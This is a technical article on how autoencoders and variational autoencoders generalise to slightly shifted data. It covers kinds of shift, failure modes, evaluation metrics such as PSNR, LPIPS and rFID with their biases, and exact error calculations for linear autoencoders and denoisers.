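# How autoencoders generalise to data slightly different from their training data

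## What an autoencoder learns and what counts as a small shift

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. It needs no labels because the input is also the target. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams introduced the idea in 1986, and people have since used autoencoders to shrink data, clean up noisy signals and flag anomalies. Many image generators also work on images that an autoencoder has compressed. The data an autoencoder receives in use rarely matches its training data exactly. The camera may change, for example, or a familiar object may appear against an unfamiliar background. How well the network still works depends on which parts of its behaviour training determined and which it left open.

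### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction error

The network has two halves. An encoder E maps an input x, say an image of 784 pixel values, to a vector z = E(x), the latent code. A decoder D maps the code back to something of the input's size. The distance between x and D(E(x)) is the reconstruction error for that input, and training adjusts the weights of both halves to make the average squared error over the N training examples as small as possible:

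L = (1/N) Σᵢ ||xᵢ − D(E(xᵢ))||²

A network with enough capacity could reduce L to zero by copying its input, which would make the code useless as a summary. The usual remedy is a bottleneck, a code much shorter than the input. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) shows how code length affects reconstruction on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. With 16 numbers in the code, the rebuilt digits are mostly legible. With 64 they are much better, and with 8 the model rebuilds a 4 as a 9. These errors occur without any shift in the data, so an error after a shift is hard to interpret without the same model's error on ordinary data for comparison.

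Other types of autoencoder change the task or constrain the code. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and must output the clean original. A masked autoencoder receives an input with parts blanked out and must output the whole. A sparse autoencoder may have a code longer than the input, but a penalty or a hard limit keeps most of the code's entries at or near zero for any one input. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) treats all three as forms of regularisation, meaning pressures on training beyond the plain loss. According to the paper, each tends to make the network less sensitive to small changes around the training examples.

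### The variational autoencoder

The variational autoencoder (VAE) also has an encoder and a decoder, but it starts from a model of how data arise. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) assume that a code z is drawn from a simple distribution p(z), the prior, which is usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input x is then drawn from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on the code. The decoder models p(x|z). The encoder takes x and outputs a distribution over codes, q(z|x), rather than a single code. This distribution is usually a Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate.

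Ideally one would train such a model by maximising log p(x), the log-likelihood of the data. That requires an integral over all possible codes, which is out of reach for a neural decoder. Kingma and Welling split the quantity in two:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Here it compares the encoder's distribution with the exact one that the decoder and prior imply. Since it is never negative, the other term can never exceed log p(x), hence its name, the evidence lower bound. Training maximises this bound, which itself has two parts:

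ELBO(x) = E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first part rewards reconstruction. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian of fixed variance, it is just the negative squared error, up to scale and a constant. The second part subtracts the rate, which for Gaussian codes has a simple formula:

rate = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ² )

The rate is zero when every μⱼ is 0 and every σⱼ is 1. In that case the encoder outputs the prior whatever the input, and the code carries no information about x. Any departure from the prior costs something, so information enters the code only where it buys enough reconstruction quality. A weight β on the rate sets the price. At β = 1 the objective is the ELBO; a smaller β lets more detail into the code, and a larger one pushes the code towards the prior. (One encoder predicts q(z|x) for all inputs, and the ELBO lost by not optimising it for each input separately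 is the amortisation gap, as Chen (2025), in *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models*, explains.)

A good ELBO does not imply a good code. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a toy problem. The data came from a hidden two-valued variable plus noise, arranged so that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the hidden value (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A very flexible VAE matched the data distribution almost perfectly, yet its rate was 0.0002 nats, because the decoder had modelled the data almost without using the code. When the same model had to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, it fitted the data just as well and had about the same ELBO, but its codes fell into two clusters, one for each hidden value.

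The amount of information in a VAE's code depends on the reconstruction loss as well as on β. Most VAEs now in practical use combine squared error with perceptual losses, which compare images by the features that another network extracts from them, and adversarial losses, which come from a network that scores how real an image looks. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, varied the mixture at five values of β between 0.1 and 5, on photographs of faces and on small natural images. In every configuration, a larger share of perceptual and adversarial losses led to a lower rate at the same β. Even with the rate held constant, the mixture changed how evenly the encoder's uncertainty was spread over the coordinates, and they warn that such changes may not be visible in the reconstructions.

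### What training leaves open

The loss L is a sum over training examples, so it constrains the composition D(E(x)) only at those points. Denoising and masking add corrupted copies of the same points, which widens the constraint slightly but does not change its nature. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018) note in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* that when a network has more than enough capacity, infinitely many functions fit all the examples exactly, and most of them cannot be expected to generalise at all. The function that training produces depends on the architecture, the regularisation and the optimisation procedure.

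The training support is the region of input space from which the training examples come. It also includes inputs that are not in the training set, such as a new digit by one of the same writers. Error on held-out data measures how well a model does on such inputs. It predicts future error only if the data are independent samples from an unchanging distribution, an assumption Kingma and Welling (2019) state in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*. Any shift, however small, breaks that assumption.

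*Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) shows that networks trained to copy the same images can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The experiment used 60,000 MNIST digits to train three networks: a 20-layer convolutional network, a 10-layer fully connected network and a single-layer fully connected network. All three reproduced the training digits and did well on new digits and blends of two digits. On patterns that were nothing like digits, only the convolutional network came close to copying its input. The data and task were the same, so the difference came from the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so a rule that copies a patch in one part of an image copies that patch anywhere.

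These networks had no bottleneck, and a network with a narrow code cannot copy everything, so the result does not carry over directly to ordinary autoencoders. But success on digits did not determine how the networks handled other inputs, and that argument still applies. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a single digit, convolutional networks of up to five layers learned a fair approximation of copying, while a 20-layer one produced the training digit whatever it received. Training also affects which function a network learns. Shallow and deep linear networks can represent essentially the same functions, but in the same study gradient descent led them to different ones. The shallow network turned unfamiliar images into something like white noise, and the deep ones drifted towards a constant output. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes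 the two roles for a related family of models, in which the architecture determines a class of functions and the optimiser selects one member of it.

Fumero and colleagues argue that regularisation also matters, because models with similarly low training loss can interpolate differently outside the training support, depending on how strong the regularisation is and how far the network's capacity exceeds what the data require.

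How far an input lies from the training data depends partly on the form in which it reaches the encoder, which designers can choose. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning*, Mousavi, Lingsch and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder only on synthetic mathematical functions and report that it reconstructs both natural photographs and solutions of the differential equations of physics. They attribute this to the way the model cuts each input into pieces and rescales every piece to a common position, size and amplitude before encoding it. In their illustration, a rapidly varying field has an effective spatial frequency of 7.83, while parts of it magnified three and nine times have frequencies of 2.53 and 0.85. The rescaled pieces resemble the training data even when the whole field does not.

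### Five kinds of small shift

A small shift changes the distribution of the test inputs but keeps the kind of data the same. It helps to think of the data as the product of factors of variation, the properties that generate an image, such as an object's size, colour or position. Five kinds of shift then stand apart:

| Kind of shift | Image example | Position relative to the training support |
|---|---|---|
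| Changed frequencies | Eights rise from a tenth of all digits to a half | Inside |
| New combination of familiar factors | A striped elephant, after training on striped zebras and grey elephants | Outside, though each factor value is familiar |
| New factor value | A chair larger than any chair in the training images | Outside along one factor |
| Mild transformation or corruption | A digit moved two pixels to the left, or slightly blurred | Often just outside |
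| Related dataset | Handwritten letters, after training on handwritten digits | Partly inside, partly outside |

The mildest shift is a change in how often each kind of image appears, because the model still reconstructs each image exactly as before and only the average error changes. Suppose the mean error is 0.06 on eights and 0.02 on all other digits. If eights go from 10% to 50% of the data, the average error rises from 0.024 to 0.040.

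New combinations of familiar factor values and new factor values both fall outside the support of the training data. A code that keeps the factors separate can represent a new combination using only familiar values in each coordinate. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) tests VAE encoders on such combinations, using animals with textures they never had in training. For a new factor value, at least one coordinate must take a value it never took in training. That value may lie between familiar ones or beyond them all, and there is little reason to expect the two cases to be equally hard.

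The right output for a corrupted input depends on the autoencoder's purpose. *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (2026) separates generalisation along the data manifold (the surface in input space on which valid images lie) from generalisation towards it. Generalising along the manifold means reconstructing a valid image that the model has not seen, and generalising towards it means restoring a damaged one. A digit moved two pixels to the left is still a valid digit, and the output should show it in its new place. If the digit has a scratch across it, a denoising autoencoder should remove the scratch but a compressor should presumably keep it, so the same reconstruction error can count as a failure for one and a success for the other.

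The direction of a transformation can matter as much as its size. One of the five-layer networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on a single 28 × 28 digit still copied images fairly well at 112 × 112 pixels but failed at 7 × 7.

A related dataset usually mixes the other four kinds of shift in unknown proportions. Handwritten letters, for example, share strokes with digits but combine them in new ways, and may come from different pens and scanners. A rise in error on such a dataset is evidence of a generalisation problem, but it is hard to tell from the rise what caused the problem.

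### Three failures

After a shift, the reconstruction can be bad, the code can be wrong, or a downstream head (a small model trained on latent codes to perform another task) can give a wrong output for a good code. Any one of these can happen without the other two, and the striped elephant illustrates all three.

Suppose the encoder encodes the image correctly, using the values that stood for "elephant" and "striped" during training. The decoder never received those two values together in training, so it may well output a grey elephant even though the code is correct.

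A code can be wrong in two ways. It is wrong for the decoder if some other code would let the same decoder rebuild the input better, which shows up as extra reconstruction error. It is wrong about the factors if its coordinates no longer represent what they did on the training data, and this can leave the reconstruction unchanged. *TimeSAE* (2026) notes that the reconstruction loss encourages the encoder to invert the decoder within the training region, but that nothing enforces this outside it. Even perfect inversion everywhere would not guarantee that the coordinates keep their meaning. For any trained encoder E and decoder D, we can choose an invertible map T of the code space that leaves all codes from the training support in place and moves some of the others. If we encode with E followed by T, and decode with the inverse of T followed by D, the two extra steps cancel and the output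 is the same as before for every possible input. The two pairs therefore have identical reconstruction error everywhere, yet they give different codes to some inputs outside the support. The loss does not prevent trained networks from drifting in this way, but whether they do is an empirical question.

A low reconstruction error does not prove that an input is familiar. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes autoencoders that learn to reconstruct outliers in the course of learning to reconstruct their training data.

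The head can fail even when the encoder and decoder both work. Suppose someone trains a classifier on the codes to tell zebras from elephants. Stripes distinguish the two in every training image, so the classifier may rely on the stripe coordinate alone. If it does, it will label the striped elephant a zebra, even if the code and reconstruction are faultless. The fix is to retrain the head on codes that include some striped elephants, without changing the autoencoder.

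## How generalisation under a shift is measured

A score on shifted data depends on the autoencoder, the test images and the metric. To find out whether the encoder, the decoder or a downstream head failed, a tester has to choose images and a metric suited to that question, then rule out other explanations for the result.

### Choosing the test data

A random split draws training and test images from the same pool, so there is no shift and the split serves as the baseline. Other designs hold back part of the data on purpose, which is easiest when a program renders the images and every factor of variation is known. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) write each image as x = g(y), where y lists the factor values and g is the rendering process. Training and test images share the same g, but their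 values of y come from non-overlapping regions.

A composition split leaves out some combinations of factor values. The model might train on small hearts and large squares, then be tested on large hearts and small squares. An interpolation split leaves out values at regular intervals within a factor's range, so the model trains on small and large hearts and is tested on medium ones. An extrapolation split leaves out all values above a threshold. Schott and colleagues use about 30% of the images for training in every split, so the training sets are about the same size but cover different parts of the factor space.

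Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs*, use a checkerboard split instead. They render images of a J-shaped Tetris piece that vary in five factors, divide the factor space into cells, and train and test on alternate cells. Every test image has nearby training images that differ from it in just one factor, so the model never has to extrapolate. They also shrink the training set in two ways. Deleting images at random leaves wider gaps between the remaining ones, while narrowing the range of factor values keeps the spacing constant. Comparing the two shows whether a model does worse because it has fewer examples or because they are farther apart.

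Real photographs rarely have factor labels, so testers usually corrupt them or switch to another dataset. A corruption benchmark adds noise, blur or snow to a standard test set, often at several strengths. Each corrupted image is easy to compare with its clean original, but the tester must decide which of the two the output should match. Schott and colleagues point out that corruption introduces a factor that was absent from training, whereas their splits only recombine or extend familiar factors. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Switching to another dataset is closest to real use, but it changes many things at once.

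### Choosing the metric

The plainest metric is the mean squared error over pixels (MSE). Image researchers often convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀( M² / MSE )

M is the largest possible pixel value. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB, and each further decibel means about 21% less MSE. A small displacement produces a large pixel error. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) describes a heart scan whose reconstruction shows the same heart, slightly deformed, but has a very large pixel error. Pixel error also favours blur, because a smooth patch is often closer to the original than sharp texture in slightly the wrong place.

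Perceptual metrics are meant to reflect how similar two images look to people better than pixel-wise metrics such as PSNR do. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS is a perceptual loss used as a score. These metrics can reverse a ranking based on PSNR. *Diffusion Autoencoders are Scalable Image Tokenizers* (2025) compares three autoencoders, and the one with the best PSNR (25.92 dB) has the worst LPIPS (0.230, where lower is better), while the one with the worst PSNR (24.10 dB) has the best LPIPS (0.102). The two models with the best LPIPS scores had LPIPS in their training loss, which may explain part of their advantage.

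Reconstruction FID, or rFID, compares two collections of images. A network called Inception turns every image into a list of features, usually 2,048 numbers. If the originals' features have mean μ and covariance A, and the reconstructions' features have mean ν and covariance B, then

rFID = ||μ − ν||² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr( (A^½ B A^½)^½ )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Nothing in the formula compares an image with its own reconstruction. An autoencoder that returned every test image as a different test image, using each one once, would score a perfect zero. Less extreme cases do occur. In a comparison in *Soft Tail-dropping for Adaptive Visual Tokenization* (2026), the autoencoder TiTok-L has a better rFID than the older Taming VQ-GAN (2.21 against 4.98) but a PSNR more than 3 dB lower.

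For a VAE, one can also compare the average ELBO across datasets. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*, define the generalisation gap as the mean ELBO on training data minus the mean ELBO on test data. To measure the effect of a shift, one can subtract the mean ELBO on shifted data from the mean ELBO on ordinary held-out data. A lower ELBO can come from worse reconstruction or a higher rate, so it helps to report both terms. Bozkurt and colleagues add that with β below 1, the training objective is no longer a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The ordinary ELBO, with β = 1, is still a lower bound for the same trained model.

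None of these metrics shows whether the code still represents the factors correctly. To test that, Schott and colleagues freeze the encoder, train a small readout network to predict the factors from the codes of training images, and apply it to the test images. For factor j the score is

R²ⱼ = 1 − MSEⱼ / σⱼ²

where MSEⱼ is the squared error of the predictions and σⱼ² is the factor's variance over the whole dataset. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, 0 means an error as large as the factor's own variance, and negative values are possible. The readout is itself a downstream head, so a low score may be its fault. Schott and colleagues checked this by giving the readout an ideal code, namely the true factors with their order and signs scrambled. It then scored at least 0.99 on the shifted test data, so the readout can generalise when the code is good.

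R² measures whether a factor is in the code but not where it is, which matters for disentangled representations. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, describe a factor that is "on" exactly when two binary coordinates differ. Neither coordinate alone carries any information about the factor, so a metric that examines coordinates one at a time cannot detect it. They instead match each factor to one coordinate, train a network to predict the factor from all the other coordinates, and measure how much accuracy drops compared with using the full code. If accuracy hardly drops, the factor is also encoded in the other coordinates.

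The last option is to measure the accuracy of a downstream head, such as a classifier, that takes the codes as input. Mahon and colleagues train a classifier on the codes of blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares, then test it on yellow circles. This measurement doesn't use the decoder. A wrong answer can come from either the code or the classifier, and retraining only the classifier on some shifted examples helps to tell which.

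| Metric | What a bad score can mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MSE, PSNR | Bad reconstruction, caused by encoder or decoder | Lost texture; a code that is wrong about the factors but decodes well |
| SSIM, LPIPS | Bad reconstruction of visible structure | Small pixel errors; the same code errors as PSNR |
| rFID | Reconstructions that differ from the originals as a group | Changes to individual images that leave the group similar |
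| ELBO | Bad reconstruction or a high rate | A code that is wrong about the factors |
| R² for factors | A wrong code or a failing readout | Any decoder failure |
| Head accuracy | A wrong code or a failing head | Any decoder failure |

### Three controls

An in-distribution baseline is the same metric computed for the same model on held-out data without the shift. Suppose a model has an MSE of 0.012 on shifted photographs. If it scores 0.011 on unshifted ones, the shift has raised the error only slightly, but if it scores 0.004, the shift has tripled the error.

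A second control is the distance from each test image x to its nearest training example:

d(x)² = minᵢ ||x − xᵢ||²

A model that stored the training set and returned the closest image would have a squared error of d(x)². If the autoencoder's squared error is near or above that value, its reconstruction is no better than this lookup. The comparison is most useful when neighbouring images look clearly different. Bozkurt and colleagues rejected a popular dataset of simple shapes because rotating a nearly convex shape changes few pixels, so a memorised neighbour would look like a good reconstruction. The J-shaped piece has a notch and no rotational symmetry, which makes such substitutions easy to spot.

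The distance from test images to their nearest training images can also explain poor results that look like a failure to handle new combinations. Bozkurt and colleagues found that their checkerboard split, with 82,000 training images, had a similar spread of nearest-neighbour distances to a random split with only 16,000. If a model does worse on the checkerboard than on a dense random split, the greater distance may be enough to explain it. As with the heart scan, though, pixel distance counts a slightly shifted copy of an image as far away.

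The third control separates encoder error from decoder error. As *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026) notes for rFID, reconstruction scores test the decoder only on codes that the encoder produces. To see what the decoder could have done, freeze it and search for the code z* that minimises ||x − D(z)||². The reconstruction error then splits into two parts:

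||x − D(E(x))||² = ( ||x − D(E(x))||² − ||x − D(z*)||² ) + ||x − D(z*)||²

The part in brackets is encoder error, and the last term is decoder error, which remains even with the best code. If the total error is 0.010 and the best code reduces it to 0.004, the encoder error is 0.006 and the decoder error is 0.004. Repeating the calculation on unshifted data shows which error the shift has increased. For a VAE, the equivalent of encoder error is the amortisation gap, which Xiao and colleagues measure on test data.

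Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, apply this idea to image tokenizers, autoencoders whose code is a sequence of entries from a fixed list. A tokenizer normally rounds each encoder output to the nearest entry. With all weights frozen, they instead searched the list for better entries, which raised PSNR by 0.9 to 1.9 dB on all twelve tokenizers they tried. On COCO, a different collection of photographs, the gains for four of these tokenizers were 96–107% of those on the original dataset, ImageNet. The shift therefore seems to have added little error from the choice of entries.

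A search may miss the best code and so underestimate the encoder's share. The difference should also be measured in the output, because different codes can decode equally well. In the same study, two searches for the same image agreed on only 55% of code positions at equal PSNR. A code that decodes better does not necessarily describe the image better. For the striped elephant of the previous section, a search might find an odd code that makes the decoder produce stripes, even though the encoder had inferred the factors correctly. The calculation would then attribute the error to the encoder, so R² is worth checking as well.

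### Simple images are easier to rebuild

Reconstruction error depends on what is in the image. *AEROBLADE* (2024) reports that autoencoders reconstruct single-coloured areas of photographs more accurately than complex ones. A shift towards simpler images can therefore lower the error even when the model generalises worse to them.

A reconstruction can have a lower MSE than another yet leave more of its image's variance unexplained. For example, an autoencoder might rebuild an image whose pixels have a variance of 0.09 with an MSE of 0.009, and an image with a variance of 0.01 with an MSE of 0.005. The second reconstruction has the better MSE and the better PSNR (23.0 dB against 20.5 dB). But a flat image of the average brightness would have an MSE equal to the variance. Relative to that baseline, the first reconstruction leaves 0.009 / 0.09 = 10% of the variance unexplained, and the second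 leaves 0.005 / 0.01 = 50%.

Dividing by the variance is a simple correction, but variance doesn't measure complexity. An image that is half black and half white has a very high variance but is trivial to describe. The ratio also becomes unstable for almost uniform images. Comparing only test images of similar complexity may not remove the effect either. *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) trained an autoencoder only on images of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, from top quarks. It still rebuilt the simpler jets from lighter particles better than the top-quark jets it was trained on, even when both images had the same number of non-zero pixels.

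### Why rFID values are hard to compare

Small test sets inflate rFID. Even when two collections of images have exactly the same distribution of features, the means of samples drawn from them will differ slightly by chance. The formula squares this difference, so it always raises the score. The covariances add many more chance differences, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about two million distinct entries. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that for Gaussian features the worst-case bias grows as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of images.

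The number of test images has a large effect on rFID at ordinary sample sizes. *Diffusion Autoencoders are Scalable Image Tokenizers* reports an rFID of 4.14 on 5,000 images and 1.24 on 50,000 for the same autoencoder. Anyone who tested it on 5,000 shifted images and compared the result with the published score for 50,000 could easily mistake the effect of the smaller sample for a failure to generalise.

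If the bias is roughly a/n for some constant a, we can estimate it from the FID at two sample sizes. Solving 4.14 = F + a/5,000 and 1.24 = F + a/50,000 gives F ≈ 0.92 for an unlimited test set. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) proposes this kind of extrapolation. The result is approximate, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no estimator of FID can be unbiased for every distribution. Chen and colleagues have since developed corrections that remove more of the bias. One of them is as accurate with 10,000 images as the older extrapolation is with 50,000.

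Using test sets of equal size helps but does not solve the problem, because the bias also depends on the model. Kubaty and colleagues show that the bias in rFID grows as reconstructions move away from their originals in feature space, so a shift that harms reconstruction probably increases the bias too. The bias can make up most of a good score, as with one of their tokenizers, whose rFID on 50,000 images falls from 0.54 to about 0.17 after correction.

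The score also depends on which features are used. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) uses a 192-number layer of Inception and warns that its values cannot be compared with the usual ones. Image size may affect the score too. The autoencoder that scored 4.14 on 5,000 images at its training resolution of 256 × 256 pixels scored 2.13 at 512 × 512, a resolution it was not trained on. The model is unlikely to work better on unfamiliar data. Inception normally receives images shrunk to about 300 pixels a side, which would hide many fine errors in the larger ones.

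Bias can even make rFID fall when the underlying distance has grown. When Kubaty and colleagues searched for better codes for a small version of TiTok on COCO, PSNR rose by 1.99 dB and rFID on 5,000 images fell from 9.31 to 8.88. Both changes seemed to be improvements, but after correction for bias, rFID had risen by 26%. The raw score fell because the new reconstructions were closer to their originals, which reduced the bias by more than the underlying distance grew.

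## Linear autoencoders, where the error can be calculated

A linear autoencoder has no activation functions. Its encoder and decoder each multiply their input by a matrix, so the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix W that reconstructs x as Wx. Simple algebra then gives the exact error after the data shifts. This error depends heavily on whether the network has to copy its input or remove noise from it.

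### Projection onto the main directions

Suppose the data have d coordinates with mean zero, and the code has only k numbers. Every possible output lies in a k-dimensional subspace, which is a line for k = 1 and a plane for k = 2. For any input, the best output is the nearest point of that subspace, and the error is the squared distance to it. Training has to find the subspace that leaves the least variance outside. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) explains that, by the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, the best W projects the data at right angles onto the top k principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions in which the training data vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the same projection.

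Gradient descent may not reach the PCA solution. In *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders*, Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026) find that the initial weights can prevent training from reaching it in very large linear autoencoders that use the same weights for encoding and decoding. The calculations below assume that training has reached the best W.

Write P for the projection, I for the identity matrix, and m and C for the mean and covariance of the test data. The expected error is

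Tr( (I − P)(C + mmᵀ) )

which is the mean square of whatever part of the test data lies outside the training subspace. Take two-dimensional data on a line through the origin, with variance 9, and a code of one number. The network learns the line and rebuilds every training point exactly. If the test data lie on a line rotated by an angle θ, a point at distance a from the origin has a component a·cos θ along the old line, which the network keeps, and a component a·sin θ at right angles to it, which the network drops. The average of a² is 9, so the expected error is 9·sin²θ. A rotation of 10° gives about 0.27, or 3% of the variance, and 20° gives about 1.05.

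Stretching the data tenfold along the line leaves the error at zero. The variance rises from 9 to 900 and many test points lie far beyond the training data, but they are all still on the line. For the same reason, the network reconstructs a distant anomaly perfectly if it lies on the line. A shift of any size therefore causes error only if it moves points off the line.

All the error in the rotated example is decoder error, as defined in the previous section, because the encoder already outputs the code of the nearest point in the subspace and no search could find a better one. Earlier, an invertible map T changed codes outside the training support without changing the training codes. This cannot happen if T is linear and the training codes span the code space, because a linear map that leaves the training codes unchanged then leaves every code unchanged.

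Training does not determine the encoder and decoder uniquely, because multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse gives the same W. A single coordinate of the code therefore need not correspond to a principal direction. Kunin and colleagues prove that with a squared penalty on the weights, the principal directions can be recovered from the decoder.

### The gain of a linear denoiser

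Write a denoiser's input as x + n, where x is the clean signal and n is noise. Consider one direction in which the signal has variance s² and the noise, which is independent of it, has variance ν². The network multiplies its input by a number w, the gain. Its output differs from x by −(1 − w)x + wn, so the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² s² + w² ν²

The first term is signal that the network removed and the second is noise that it let through. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

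w = s² / (s² + ν²)

and a smallest possible error of s²ν² / (s² + ν²). The network passes strong directions almost unchanged and shrinks weak ones. With several directions, the same calculation leads to the Wiener filter, which dates from the 1940s and which Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime*, use as their standard of comparison.

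Suppose two directions have training variances of 4 and 0.25, with noise of variance 0.25 in each. In the test data, the two variances are swapped, but the gains keep their trained values.

| | First direction | Second direction | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain after training | 0.94 | 0.50 | |
| Error on data like the training data | 0.235 (variance 4) | 0.125 (variance 0.25) | 0.36 |
| Error after the swap | 0.222 (variance 0.25) | 1.063 (variance 4) | 1.28 |

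The subspace is the whole plane both before and after the change, so a plain linear autoencoder with a two-number code would have zero error each time. The denoiser's error more than triples, nearly all because it halves the signal along a direction that now carries most of it. Returning the noisy input unchanged would have given an error of only 0.50. This time the error comes from the encoder, because the decoder can produce any point in the plane.

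A shift in the noise can raise the error almost as much as the swap does, but mostly because denoising becomes harder. If the signal keeps its training variances but the noise variance rises from 0.25 to 1, the error becomes 1.21. A denoiser retrained for the stronger noise would still have an error of 1.00, so the outdated gains account for only 0.21. After the swap, by contrast, retraining would bring the error back to 0.36. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the error with that of a model retrained on the shifted data, not just with an in-distribution baseline.

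Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, describe the tendency to ignore low-variance directions as a benefit of well-tuned noise. It is a benefit as long as those directions stay unimportant. A limited training set can strengthen the tendency to ignore them. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that estimating a denoiser's covariance from a finite sample acts, on average, like a higher noise level and so lowers the gains.

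### A shift within the training subspace

*Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia, 2023) considers both the subspace and the gains. The clean images lie in an r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, and the number of training images, N, grows in proportion to d while r stays fixed. The training images need not be independent, and the test images can lie anywhere in the subspace. The paper's toy example is training on pictures of German shepherds and collies, then denoising pictures of pomeranians and poodles. This can work if the training pictures span the features that dog pictures share.

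Each training image receives one draw of noise, spread evenly over all d directions. W is the matrix that best maps the noisy images to the clean ones, or the smallest such matrix if several fit equally well. If X holds n clean test images and the noise on each has an expected squared length of η², the test error is the average over the training noise of

(1/n) ‖X − WX‖² + (η²/d) ‖W‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. The two terms, called bias and variance, are the removed signal and the surviving noise of the gain calculation.

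The main theorem evaluates both. Let γ = d/N. For each principal direction i of the training data, let aᵢ be the sum of the squared training coordinates along it, and let tᵢ be the mean squared test coordinate. With training noise of expected squared length 1 per image, as in the experiments, and leaving out small remainders, the formulas are:

| | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| More images than dimensions (γ < 1) | Σᵢ tᵢ / (1 + γaᵢ)² | (η²/d) · γ²/(1 − γ) · Σᵢ aᵢ(aᵢ + 1) / (1 + γaᵢ)² |
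| Fewer images than dimensions (γ > 1) | Σᵢ tᵢ / (1 + aᵢ)² | (η²/d) · γ/(γ − 1) · Σᵢ aᵢ / (1 + aᵢ) |

The clean test images affect the error only through tᵢ, so a shift within the subspace changes the bias but not the variance. For γ < 1, the bias is the same as in the gain calculation, because 1/(1 + γaᵢ) equals 1 − w when s² = aᵢ/N and ν² = 1/d.

If the training signal along every direction grows in proportion to N, the bias shrinks as 1/N² and the variance only as 1/N. With enough data, a shift within the subspace therefore hardly matters. Swapping the variances raised the error so much because the noise in each direction was as strong as the weaker signal. Kausik and colleagues, by contrast, spread a fixed amount of noise over thousands of directions, so little of it interferes with the signal in any one direction.

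They also bound the effect of replacing one test distribution with another. If the distributions have means m₁ and m₂ and covariances C₁ and C₂ within the subspace, their expected errors G₁ and G₂ satisfy, up to small remainders,

|G₂ − G₁| ≤ r / (1 + f·a_min)² · ‖C₂ − C₁ + m₂m₂ᵀ − m₁m₁ᵀ‖

Here a_min is the smallest aᵢ, and f is γ when γ < 1 and 1 otherwise. The bound depends only on means and covariances because the squared error of a linear map is a quadratic function of its input. The direction with the least training signal sets the size of the bound, so the bound can be very loose. For the swapped variances, the same argument gives an upper bound of 2.65 on the rise, while the actual rise was 0.92.

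### The error peak

Both variance formulas grow without limit as N approaches d. When the training signal is strong, the variance is roughly (r/d)η² times a multiplier, where (r/d)η² is the noise that a perfect projection would let through. The multiplier is 1/(1 − γ) when there are more images than dimensions and γ/(γ − 1) when there are fewer. For small colour images with d = 3,072, it is 1.5 at 1,000 training images, 43 at 3,000 and 2.0 at 6,000. Adding data can therefore make the denoiser much worse before making it better, a pattern known as double descent.

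The training noise causes the peak. Noise normally keeps W small, because a large W would amplify it and worsen the fit. When N is close to d, however, a random noise matrix is almost zero in some directions, so W can become very large in those directions without adding much error on the training images. Fresh noise at test time is not close to zero in those directions, and W amplifies it.

Ghane and colleagues find the same multiplier, N/(N − d), for Gaussian data that fill all d dimensions, provided that the training noise matches the test noise and a technical condition on the covariances holds. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections on the Generalization* (Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) compares several linear models and finds that the error of a denoising autoencoder has a pronounced peak near d = N, even with a bottleneck, while the error of a plain autoencoder has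 no peak. Adding a skip connection, which adds the input directly to the output so that the network only has to predict the noise, partly flattens the peak.

The variance does not depend on the clean test images, so the peak appears in the same place with or without a shift, and an in-distribution baseline will show it.

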